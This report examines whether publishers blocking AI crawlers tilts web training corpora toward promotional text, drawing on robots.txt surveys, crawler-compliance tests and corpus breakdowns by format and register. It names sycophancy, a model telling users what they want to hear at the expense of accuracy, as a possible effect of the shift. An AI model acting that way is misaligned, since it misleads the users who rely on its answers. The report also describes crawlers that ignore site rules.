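# How the withdrawal of expert writing from the open web changes AI training data and model behaviour

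## What is the worry, and what must be true for it to hold?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their knowledge from text that their developers collect from the web. Since 2023 many publishers have blocked the crawlers that collect this text or started to charge for access. Companies and campaigners who write to win customers or supporters have little reason to do the same. If careful writing becomes harder to collect and promotional writing doesn't, the training data will contain a larger share of promotional writing, which may affect how confident models sound, how readily they flatter users and how well they persuade.

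In an invented example, two web pages address whether magnesium tablets help people sleep. One is a review article in a medical journal by doctors who gathered the trials, gave less weight to the badly run ones, and concluded that the tablets might help some patients a little but that nobody should be confident about it. Two other doctors checked the draft, and the journal charges $40 to read the article. The other page belongs to a shop that sells magnesium. It describes the one trial with a striking result, quotes happy customers, and ends with a button to buy. Every statement on it may be true. The page is free, and the owner would be glad to have an AI company copy it, since a chatbot that has learned from it might recommend the tablets.

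People made this complaint about human readers before they made it about AI. Current Affairs' *The Truth Is Paywalled But The Lies Are Free* (2020) set the subscription-only New York Times against the free InfoWars, and a $14.95 scholarly refutation of claims about race and IQ against the free YouTube videos that spread them. The essay added that the free version of a journal article is often a draft from before peer review. A determined human reader can still pay, or go to a library. A crawler mostly takes what the server sends. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, put the current version briefly: the more valuable the content, the likelier its owner is to hold it back. (Both work for organisations that campaign for an open web.)

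### From web page to chatbot

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Developers run their own crawlers, but many also rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose public archive has taken in hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024, *Consent in Crisis*). Common Crawl deliberately does not curate what it collects, so developers have to filter it. They use rules and classifiers, called quality filters, to remove duplicates, junk and personal details such as addresses. The remaining text is a pretraining corpus, and developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

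AI companies disclose little about their own corpora, so researchers mostly study open ones. Five matter here, all of which draw on Common Crawl:

- C4 comes from a single crawl, of April 2019, and covers about 16 million web domains.
- RefinedWeb covers crawls from 2008 to February 2023 and about 33 million domains.
- Dolma covers crawls from May 2020 to June 2023 and about 45 million domains.
- FineWeb is a cleaned English corpus with separate releases for different years, which makes it useful for tracking change.
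- FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that an automatic grader rated as educational, with at least 3 points out of 5.

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the token that really came next more probable. Over a whole corpus this amounts to minimising

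$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, and this is why the mix of sources could matter. Suppose that expert pages on magnesium and sleep say "it works" 20% of the time and sellers' pages say so 95% of the time. From equal amounts of both, a model that cannot tell the two kinds of page apart learns a probability of 57.5%. Remove half the expert pages and the figure rises to 70%, although nobody has written a new word of advertising. The numbers are made up, and the condition "cannot tell the two kinds of page apart" is doing a lot of work. A model that has picked up how journals write and how shops write can keep separate expectations for each, and then the mix matters less.

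Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a correctness check.

All this is separate from retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a page to answer one user's question. Retrieved text becomes part of the model's input for that conversation and does not change its parameters. At OpenAI, GPTBot collects text for training, OAI-SearchBot serves ChatGPT's search feature, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's request calls for it. The medical journal could therefore block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. However, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) points out that if a company trains on its users' chats, a page that ChatGPT-User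 fetched may end up in the training data.

### How a page leaves the corpus

Site owners can state limits on how their content is used, or enforce them. The *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025), a record of a meeting on internet standards, classifies terms of service and the robots.txt file as declarative controls, and paywalls and crawler blocking as active ones.

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994. It is a plain text file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to leave alone. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces this example from a draft standard:

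```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The top line identifies who the rules apply to, which is normally a single crawler such as GPTBot but here is a proposed common label for all AI training. The next line blocks the whole site, and the last reopens one folder. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) specifies that when two rules conflict, the more specific one applies. The press kit therefore stays available for training while the rest of the site does not, which is a small example of the worry about training data.

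Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all promised on 30 October 2026 to honour the new label, but none had begun to do so when Sasson wrote two days later. The label departs from earlier practice by restricting how a page is used, not whether it is fetched. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes* that, just the week before, Google was explaining that robots.txt covers crawling and not what happens to the content afterwards.

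Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Koster and colleagues state that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the rules. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report that 30% of all scrapes break explicit robots.txt instructions. Both findings can be right, because many other operators also scrape the web.

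A site can use its terms of service to set more specific restrictions, such as a ban on AI training alone or on commercial use. Because these terms are a legal agreement, they may be enforceable, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore them in practice. Longpre and colleagues also found that a site's terms often conflict with its robots.txt.

A site can block crawlers at its server by refusing requests from internet addresses that crawler operators are known to use. This does not require the operator's cooperation, but an operator can evade the block by disguising where its requests come from.

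Even a paywall, which should be the strongest barrier to crawlers, sometimes fails. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor and hide it with a script that runs in the browser, so a crawler that does not run the script gets the whole text. In November 2025, The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl had taken paywalled articles from major news sites, in an investigation excerpted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*. Skrenta (2025), the nonprofit's director, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that its crawler does not go behind paywalls, log in to sites or evade restrictions. Both accounts could be true if the sites sent the crawler the full text. Skrenta also explained that Common Crawl cannot edit archives it has already published, so a publisher who opts out now mainly withholds future pages.

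AI companies can sometimes still get the text of a page that is closed to crawlers. Nieman Lab's *You'll get what you pay for* (2024) described paywalls as a step towards licensing the same text to those companies.

### Expert writing, persuasive content and their stand-ins

Here, expert writing means text by people who know the subject, which editors, reviewers or peers check before or after publication. Persuasive content is text written mainly to get readers to buy, believe or support something. This definition depends on the text's purpose, so a health ministry's vaccination campaign is persuasive even though it may be entirely accurate. Expert writing can also be wrong, even after peer review. Persuasive content tends to leave out the evidence on the other side, such as the disappointing trials that the magnesium shop had no reason to mention, and checking every line of a corpus for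 accuracy can miss this problem. Current Affairs made a similar criticism of the New York Times, whose facts it thought mostly sound but misleadingly arranged.

Hardly any studies compare experts with marketers directly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted news outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for political leaning and factual reporting. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compares misinformation sites with more reputable ones, and other researchers have compared state-controlled media with independent media. These comparisons are a fair guide to who withdraws because the incentives are similar. Propagandists and shops both gain from being copied, while newspapers that depend on subscriptions lose. The comparisons are a weaker guide to how the withdrawal affects a model, because learning from false reports may have quite different effects from learning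 from true but one-sided ones, and supplement shops have no ratings for factual reporting.

Three properties of the model are at issue. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Persuasiveness is how far a model's text changes people's attitudes, which researchers measure by comparing those attitudes before and after people read the text.

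### The four claims in the argument

The worry is a chain of claims, each of which can fail separately:

1. Experts and their publishers withdraw text from AI training at a higher rate than persuaders do.
2. The mix of text in pretraining corpora changes as a result.
3. A model that learns from the changed mix behaves differently, with worse calibration, more sycophancy or more persuasive power.
4. Post-training does not undo the difference.

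If each of the four claims is 70% likely given the ones above it, the whole chain is only about 24% likely. That figure doesn't justify dismissing the worry, but good evidence for one claim does little to support the others.

Withdrawal changes the ratio of expert to persuasive text only if the two leave at different rates. Equal rates shrink the corpus but leave the ratio unchanged. If a fraction $a$ of expert text and a fraction $b$ of persuasive text leave, the ratio is multiplied by $(1-a)/(1-b)$. The rates appear to differ. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets rated highly for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of shopping sites. If those shares of sites were also shares of text, the ratio would fall by a little more than half.

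Figures on robots.txt restrictions do not measure shares of text in a finished corpus, because old copies remain in circulation and filters may favour or discard the pages at issue. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media and towards the sites of organisations and shops, but they inferred this from which sites were blocking crawlers. Such a shift would also remove a lot of non-expert writing from forums and social media. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the "educational quality" of FineWeb. The share of text that would qualify for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. This is evidence against a simple decline, but the grader rates how instructive a passage is, regardless of who wrote or checked it, so a clear, friendly explanation of magnesium on a shop's website might well pass.

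The claim about model behaviour needs experiments that change only the training text. A correlation between newer corpora and, say, more flattering chatbots would be weak evidence, because developers change so much else from one model to the next.

The effect of post-training is the hardest part to judge from the outside. Post-training could repair the damage by rewarding the model for admitting doubt about magnesium, whatever the base model had learned. It could also be a bigger source of the same faults if raters prefer confident and agreeable answers, in which case the loss of medical journals from the open web would explain only a small part of how a chatbot behaves. An experiment that tests only the base model cannot show which of these is true.

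## Which sites have closed to AI crawlers, and which have stayed open?

Few websites had any rules for AI crawlers before 2023. Longpre and colleagues tracked the change using archived monthly copies of robots.txt files and terms of service, from 2016 to April 2024, for the sites in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these corpora came from sites that banned at least one major AI or archive crawler from every page. By April 2024, the share had reached 5% for C4 and almost 7% for RefinedWeb. Among the roughly 2,000 largest sources of text in each corpus, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. About half of these largest sources are news outlets.

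Terms of service look far stricter, with about 45% of C4's tokens coming from sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use. That estimate has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points. Clauses that mention generative AI only became common in 2024, so much of the 45% probably comes from older bans on scraping in general. Since most crawlers ignore terms of service, the 5% is the better guide to what a well-behaved developer would have lost by then.

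Among news sites, most of the rise came in the months after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted 578,000 websites of all kinds that mentioned GPTBot in their robots.txt by November. *Is Misinformation More Open?* has the most useful series, built from archived files. The share of reputable news sites that banned GPTBot rose from 16% in September 2023 to 45% in January 2024 and 53% in May 2024, and was 52% a year later. These sites kept adding other crawlers to their bans. The share that banned ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, rose from 6.5% in May 2024 to 42% in May 2025. The share that banned CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl and so matters most for open corpora, rose from 5% in September 2023 to 48% in May 2025.

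Data on the whole web up to late 2026 comes only from snapshots of different sets of sites, not from a comparable series. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites banned GPTBot in August and September 2025, and 9.5% banned CCBot. Among the thousand most visited, 25.2% banned GPTBot. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt AnswerIndex could read, 17.8% banned CCBot and 16.8% banned GPTBot.

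These numbers depend on how blocking is counted. AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot, because it counted every site that refused to serve its robots.txt as blocking all crawlers. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat such a refusal as the absence of any rules, and AnswerIndex corrected the figure four days later. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from September 2026, reports that nearly four in ten top sites are closed to AI crawlers that follow the rules. Zyte sells scraping tools, and its figure is more than double AnswerIndex's corrected one. About one in six popular sites seems the safer estimate.

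### Reliable and unreliable news

News outlets rated highly for factual reporting have disallowed AI crawlers at a much higher rate than outlets with lower ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets with a high factual rating, 55.4% disallowed GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with a mixed rating and 3.7% of those with a low one. The gap by political leaning was similar, with 58.0% of neutral outlets disallowing GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

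The gap is new, so it does not simply reflect a long habit among careful publishers of keeping robots out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted about 15,000 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, 2.6% of the sites with a balanced audience and 3.0% of those with a lopsided one banned CCBot. By 2025, 18.5% of the balanced sites banned GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the strongly partisan sites on either side.

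*Is Misinformation More Open?* uses the same ratings but counts sites that ban any of 63 AI crawlers. Of 3,179 reputable news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% banned at least one, compared with 9.1% of 493 misinformation sites. In the archived files, the share of reputable sites with a ban rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. The average reputable site named 15.5 AI crawlers, and the average misinformation site named fewer than one.

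Popularity could explain some of this, because the reputable sites in the sample tend to be larger, and large sites have lawyers and web teams. To test this, *Is Misinformation More Open?* compares the popularity rankings of the sites that ban at least one AI crawler, 1,908 of them reputable and 45 not. The two groups' rankings are similar down to about the 10,000th most popular site on the web and differ below that, which suggests that popularity is not the only factor. A manual check supports this, finding that 10 of the 14 misinformation sites that ranked in the top 10,000 and could be reached had no bans on AI crawlers.

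That is a fairly weak test. The other four sites are 29% of the 14, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, so popularity probably matters, but 14 sites are too few to show how much. A better test would compare the rates for reputable and misinformation sites of similar rank.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* also describes a test of blocking at the server, which requested each site's homepage under a neutral name and then under the name ClaudeBot. In this test the gap between reputable and misinformation sites disappeared, with 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refusing ClaudeBot. For an older Anthropic crawler name, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Hardly any of the misinformation sites that refused both names had a matching rule in robots.txt, so some of these refusals may come from security software rather than a decision about AI.

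This makes the two groups look much more similar than the robots.txt figures do, but it probably changes the mix of text very little. Robots.txt alone leaves ClaudeBot about 58% of the reputable sites and 97% of the misinformation sites. If servers then block it from a random quarter of each group, it keeps 44% and 72%, and the ratio between the two is still about 0.6. For reputable sites, server blocking does seem roughly random with respect to robots.txt rules. Of those that refused both Anthropic names at the server, 47% also banned both in robots.txt, close to the rate among reputable sites generally.

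### Shops and startups

Most marketing isn't false, so misinformation sites are a poor stand-in for it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 4.0% rate for shopping sites is more direct evidence about sellers. Shopping is also the largest category among the million most visited sites, at 18.6%.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how marketing sites treat AI crawlers. It covers a random sample of 600 companies backed by Y Combinator, a startup investor, that sell software or financial services, mostly to other businesses. Such companies want their websites to be found, and the sites contain mostly marketing and product documentation. On 7 October 2026, 569 of the sites gave a usable answer. Eighteen of them, or 3.2%, blocked at least one training crawler; given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 2.0% and 4.9%. In their robots.txt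 files, 467 sites named no AI crawler at all and 98 named GPTBot, but only 11 sites blocked GPTBot from any of the pages tested, such as the homepage, the price list and the blog.

Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells measurements of how visible a business is in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, which they disclose. They fixed their counting rules before reading the sampled files, but they withhold the names of the sites, which makes individual results hard for others to check. Still, their figure is close to the one that the academics Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for shops a year earlier.

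The next table compares the GPTBot figures. The startup row comes from Mehri and colleagues, and the other rows come from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti.

| Kind of site | Share that bans GPTBot |
|---|---|
| News, high factual rating | 55.4% |
| News, mixed factual rating | 8.4% |
| News, low factual rating | 3.7% |
| Education | 9.0% |
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| Startup companies | 1.9% |
| All of the million most visited sites | 10.6% |

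### Why publishers close and sellers don't

For more than twenty years, publishers let search engines copy their pages because search engines sent readers back, but chatbots and AI summaries often answer the question directly. Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches that didn't. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid crawler access, points out that Pew may have misclassified some searches because it re-ran them afterwards to see which ones produced a summary. In Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI*, a Telegraph executive explains the bans on AI crawlers by saying that there is "almost no value exchange".

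Publishers also ban crawlers so that they can sell access. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones, which owns the Journal, switched in May 2026 from banning particular crawlers to banning every crawler not on an approved list of more than 60. Three of those on the list belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. A Dow Jones executive told Deck that the new policy signals to others that they must negotiate, and News Corp's chief executive has said that the company will sue those who won't pay. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publisher sites, including Reuters and The Register, now ban all crawlers by default.

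Sites also block crawlers because serving bots costs money. Deck cites a count in which bots accounted for 34% of page views on more than 5,000 randomly chosen websites, and about 29% of those bots were related to AI.

Publishers' choices about which crawlers to allow fit this commercial explanation. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, by the consultancy FT Strategies, found that 60 of 70 large publishers restricted at least one AI crawler by name, but all 70 left some access to Googlebot, which still brings them readers. If the motive is commercial, outlets with lower ratings may also restrict crawlers once they have something to sell. Fox News began to ban eight training crawlers between 19 and 25 November 2026, according to AnswerIndex.

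A publisher may also lift its ban on an AI company's crawler once that company pays for a licence. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,455 consistently popular sites and found 484 that lifted restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast. The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde likewise allowed OpenAI's crawlers in 2025 while banning others. Counts of GPTBot bans therefore miss publishers that admit only paying AI companies, and bans on CCBot are a better indicator of what open corpora lose.

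Sellers want AI systems to repeat their message. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), which grew out of search engine optimisation, is the practice of writing and arranging pages to make that happen. Liu and colleagues found 79 popular sites whose robots.txt expressly allowed GPTBot, including shops and well-known right-wing misinformation sites. They suspect that the shops want customers and the misinformation sites want to spread their claims through chatbots, but they did not ask the owners. AnswerIndex found that 11.3% of the 10,000 most popular sites publish an llms.txt file, a proposed format for guiding AI systems to a site's content. WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, added one in November.

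Some news companies restrict AI crawlers while also working to help brands appear in AI answers. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that Time, which now admits only approved crawlers, is developing a product that sells brands advice on generative engine optimization (GEO).

GEO explains less than it seems to, though. Only 15 of the 569 startups banned a training crawler while leaving the search crawlers alone, and most had written no rules for AI. The simplest explanation is that copying doesn't hurt them, so they haven't bothered to write any. A sales page has the same effect on a training corpus whether the company left it open deliberately or through neglect.

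### Do the crawlers obey?

A ban in robots.txt only changes a corpus if the crawler that feeds the corpus complies with it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested crawlers' compliance on a busy Duke University website. They replaced the site's robots.txt every two weeks with a stricter version and recorded what share of each robot's requests the current rules allowed. The strictest version banned nearly all robots from every page, so a compliant robot would request only the robots.txt file and score 1. GPTBot and ClaudeBot scored 1. PerplexityBot scored 0.20, and Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 0.03.

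Partial bans worked less well. When the file allowed one folder and blocked the rest, ClaudeBot stayed within that folder, but only about 31% of GPTBot's requests did. These results come from one site over two weeks, and GPTBot may not have re-read the file promptly after it changed. If the same happens on other sites, publishers who try to open a few pages and block the rest may protect fewer pages than they intend.

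Liu and colleagues set up two websites whose robots.txt files banned AI crawlers, then waited six months. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed the ban, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider fetched the robots.txt file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without checking the file, although it obeyed when the researchers prompted a visit. The researchers also tested 23 outside services that fetch pages for add-on apps in ChatGPT, and 20 of them never checked the file.

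The company TollBit reported that 30% of scrapes by AI bots in late 2025 broke explicit robots.txt rules, a figure that covers bots of all kinds, including services like these. *terms.txt* recounts that in August 2025 the network company Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared crawlers to reach sites that had banned its declared one.

So the bans probably keep new pages out of Common Crawl and out of whatever OpenAI and Anthropic collect with their declared crawlers, but they do little against developers who ignore them. As a result, the training data of developers who follow the rules tilts further towards persuasive text, at least before they license anything. The number of developers who follow the rules is growing. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that Anthropic has joined Google, Microsoft and OpenAI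 in backing a common robots.txt label for refusing AI training, though each has its own timetable.

### Blocking by default

Until recently, site owners had to act to keep AI crawlers out. Cloudflare is changing this. Its network sits between websites and their visitors and, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, delivers content for nearly 20% of the internet. This position lets it block a crawler even if the crawler ignores robots.txt. Few owners used this blocking when it was an optional setting. Liu and colleagues found that 107 of 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites (5.7%) had it turned on in October 2024.

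In July 2026 Cloudflare announced stricter defaults starting on 15 September. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* describes a plan to block training crawlers, but not search crawlers, on new domains' pages that display ads. Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot complicated this because they collect pages for both search and training in a single visit. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* proposed blocking these crawlers too wherever an owner had chosen to block training, so those sites could have lost their place in search results.

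On the day, Cloudflare made a milder change, introducing a setting called Disallow AI Training and moving existing sites onto it, according to Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*. The setting blocks GPTBot and ClaudeBot but lets Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot keep crawling for search. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes the arrangement as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Disallowing AI training had already become the default for ad-supported sites in August, Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. Cloudflare's *Say it once* (2026) introduced a companion tool that automatically copies an owner's settings into robots.txt.

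Default settings could affect AI crawlers' access more than all the deliberate bans of the past two years. In May 2026, Thunderbit, a software vendor, found Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt text on 4.5% of the sites it could read among the top 10,000. It estimated that blocking AI crawlers by default for new accounts would raise the overall blocking rate by 5 to 8 percentage points. This estimate is only a rough guide because it comes from a vendor and assumes a somewhat different policy.

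A default rule that depends on ads will mainly affect publishers. Longpre and colleagues found automatic ads on 53% of the largest text sources in their corpora and on only 5% of randomly chosen sites. The rule covers a newspaper article with a shoe advert beside it, but usually not the shoe company's own website. Among the startups that Mehri and colleagues examined, only one of 496 robots.txt files contained Cloudflare's managed section. Unlike newspapers' own bans, though, a default will also close clickbait sites, because ads fund plenty of poor writing too.

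### Expert writing that stays open

The gap is smaller outside news, where a lot of expert writing has no paywall or advertising to protect. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its text, and the whole encyclopaedia is available as a download, so a crawler ban would keep very little from a developer. Works by the US federal government are mostly free of copyright within the United States. Researchers post preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, on public servers such as arXiv. The doctors who reviewed the magnesium trials could put a free version of their article online even if the journal charges for the final one.

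Free journal articles have also become common. Piwowar, Priem and colleagues (2018) estimated in *The State of OA* that at least 28% of all scholarly articles were free to read, and 45% of those from 2015, the most recent year they examined. These articles aren't always free to copy, however. The most common kind of free article in their sample was on the publisher's own website without an open licence. The publisher can close such a page to crawlers, or to everybody, at any time.

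Education sites, a category that includes universities, schools and science sites, block AI crawlers much less often than news sites do. In the table above, 9.0% of them ban GPTBot, which is slightly below the average for the million most visited sites and about twice the rate for shops. If we again assume that the share of sites blocking equals the share of text lost, the closures would cut the ratio of educational to shopping text by only about 5%, compared with more than half for highly rated news. On this evidence, the concern applies mostly to journalism. But the education category mixes expert writing with course portals and university login pages, and there is no separate rate for academic journals, the part of the category with the most to sell.

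Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also traced samples of FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, to their source pages. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that were off limits to Common Crawl's crawler by August 2025. That is about double the share of popular sites that ban the crawler. Part of the difference may be due to size, since large sites both supply more text and ban crawlers more often. A page can also count as educational without an expert having written it.

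The volume of open expert text also limits how far it can replace lost journalism. Longpre and colleagues estimated that academic sites supplied about 3% of C4's tokens, encyclopaedias and databases 3.5%, and government sites 1%, compared with 11.5% from news. The margins of error are wide, particularly for encyclopaedias.

A university library or preprint server that does not object to AI training may still restrict robots to keep its site running. Kim and colleagues point to accounts of AI scrapers sending so many requests that they took public, data-rich websites offline. Changes in access can be hard to interpret from outside. Between 19 and 25 November 2026, bmj.com, the website of a major medical publisher, stopped returning its robots.txt file to AnswerIndex's checker. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may then treat the site as unrestricted, but the server may equally have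 begun to block unfamiliar robots. In the same week, the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, made its file readable again, and the file allowed all 14 AI crawlers on AnswerIndex's list.

Unlike publishers, many individual experts with their own websites don't know how to close them to AI crawlers. The best evidence comes from artists rather than writers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After an explanation, three-quarters of that group said they would probably use it. The website builder Squarespace has a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, but only 17% of 293 artists' websites on Squarespace had it on. If doctors and engineers who write blogs are similar, much of their work remains open to crawlers whether they want that or not.

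Writers and artists can also stop posting their work, which blocking rates don't measure. Many of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed had begun to share less of their work online. For expert text, the clearest case is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less helpful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Beginners and experienced users both cut back, so the loss was not limited to easy questions.

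Programmers probably posted less on Stack Overflow mainly because they could ask a chatbot in private, rather than in protest against AI training. Questions asked privately produced no public answers. Stack Overflow's owner later signed a licensing deal with OpenAI and lifted its ban on GPTBot, as Liu and colleagues note. This reopened the archive to OpenAI, but the archive still lacked the answers that programmers had stopped writing.

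## How much training text is persuasive, and has the mix shifted?

Web crawlers don't record whether a page was written to inform or to sell, so researchers have to sort the text afterwards. They sort it by website, by the topic and format of each page, or by register, meaning the kind of text used for a particular situation and purpose, such as news, instructions or advertising. Counts by format and by register suggest that commercial and promotional pages supply roughly 15% to 19% of the tokens in English web text. It is harder to say whether that share has grown, because most measurements over time concern news outlets.

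### Sorting by website

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti randomly sampled a billion tokens from a 2025 Common Crawl release and sorted the source sites into Cloudflare's categories. The sample contained less adult material and more German than the million most visited sites, but the mix was otherwise similar. At this coarse level, two years of blocking had no obvious effect on Common Crawl.

A website's category is a poor guide to its individual pages, though. A newspaper's site may carry sponsored articles, and a hospital's may carry appeals for donations. There are also far too many websites to rate by hand. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 pages each, and another 14.7 million with fewer, in 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. By comparison, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had ratings for fewer than 4,000 news outlets.

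### Sorting by topic and format

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer to sort individual pages. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, had a large language model label about 100,000 pages, and trained two small classifiers to reproduce its labels. The classifiers then assigned one topic and one format to every page in the 200 billion tokens. They would probably label the magnesium shop's sales page "Health" and "Product Page".

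Product pages make up 11.5% of the tokens, announcements by organisations (including press releases) 3.4%, spam and short adverts 2.2%, and organisations' "about us" pages 1.7%. Together they account for 18.8%.

The formats closest to expert writing are academic writing (2.7%) and "knowledge articles" (3.6%). Knowledge articles have a neutral style and come from a reputable source or a moderated platform such as Wikipedia. By this count, the corpus has about three times as much promotional text as expert text. If we also count news articles (9.0%) and longer nonfiction by journalists and other professional writers (6.6%), the expert share rises to 21.9%, slightly more than the promotional share. Much of that journalism is edited, which is a reason to include some of it, but it also contains plenty of opinion and routine reporting by people with no special knowledge of the subject.

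Neither group is the bulk of the web. Personal blogs are the largest format, with 22.9% of the tokens.

These labels match the large model's fairly well. On pages where the large model was confident, the small format classifier gave the same label 91.8% of the time overall, and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst. These figures don't measure how often a human reader would agree with either model.

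### Sorting by register

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts by register for the English part of HPLT v2, a public collection of web text from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The labels come from a classifier trained on web pages that people had sorted by hand. It scores each document for every register and assigns every label that scores above 0.4.

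The table shows the nine main registers. The token counts are from Myntti and colleagues, and the last column shows each count as a share of the total for all nine.

| Register | Typical contents | Tokens (billions) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational Description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 24.4% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 19.1% |
| Informational Persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 14.8% |
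| Opinion | Opinionated texts, sermons | 416 | 14.6% |
| Interactive Discussion | Forums | 314 | 11.0% |
| Machine Translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 | 10.7% |
| How-to Instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 3.5% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 1.1% |
| Lyrical | Songs, poems | 20 | 0.7% |

Advertisements and commercial pages come to 421 billion tokens, or about 15% of the sum. The percentage is approximate because a document with several labels may add its tokens to more than one row, while a document with no label adds nothing to the sum. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23.6% of the English documents have more than one label. Myntti and colleagues also list 781 billion tokens for the subregister Description, which is more than the 695 billion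 for Informational Description, the register it belongs to. That should be impossible if both figures follow the same counting rule.

The definition of persuasion affects the estimate more than these technical problems do. Sermons and many opinion columns also count as persuasive. Adding the whole Opinion register would raise the persuasive share from 15% to 29%. That is surely too high, because the register also includes honest product reviews by people with nothing to sell, but some of the register should be counted.

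The table has no separate row for expert writing because registers classify texts by their function, and a careful amateur, a professor and a marketing department can all write descriptions. Informational Description, for example, includes both an encyclopaedia article that many editors have corrected and an anonymous health site that nobody has checked.

### Marketing that reads like something else

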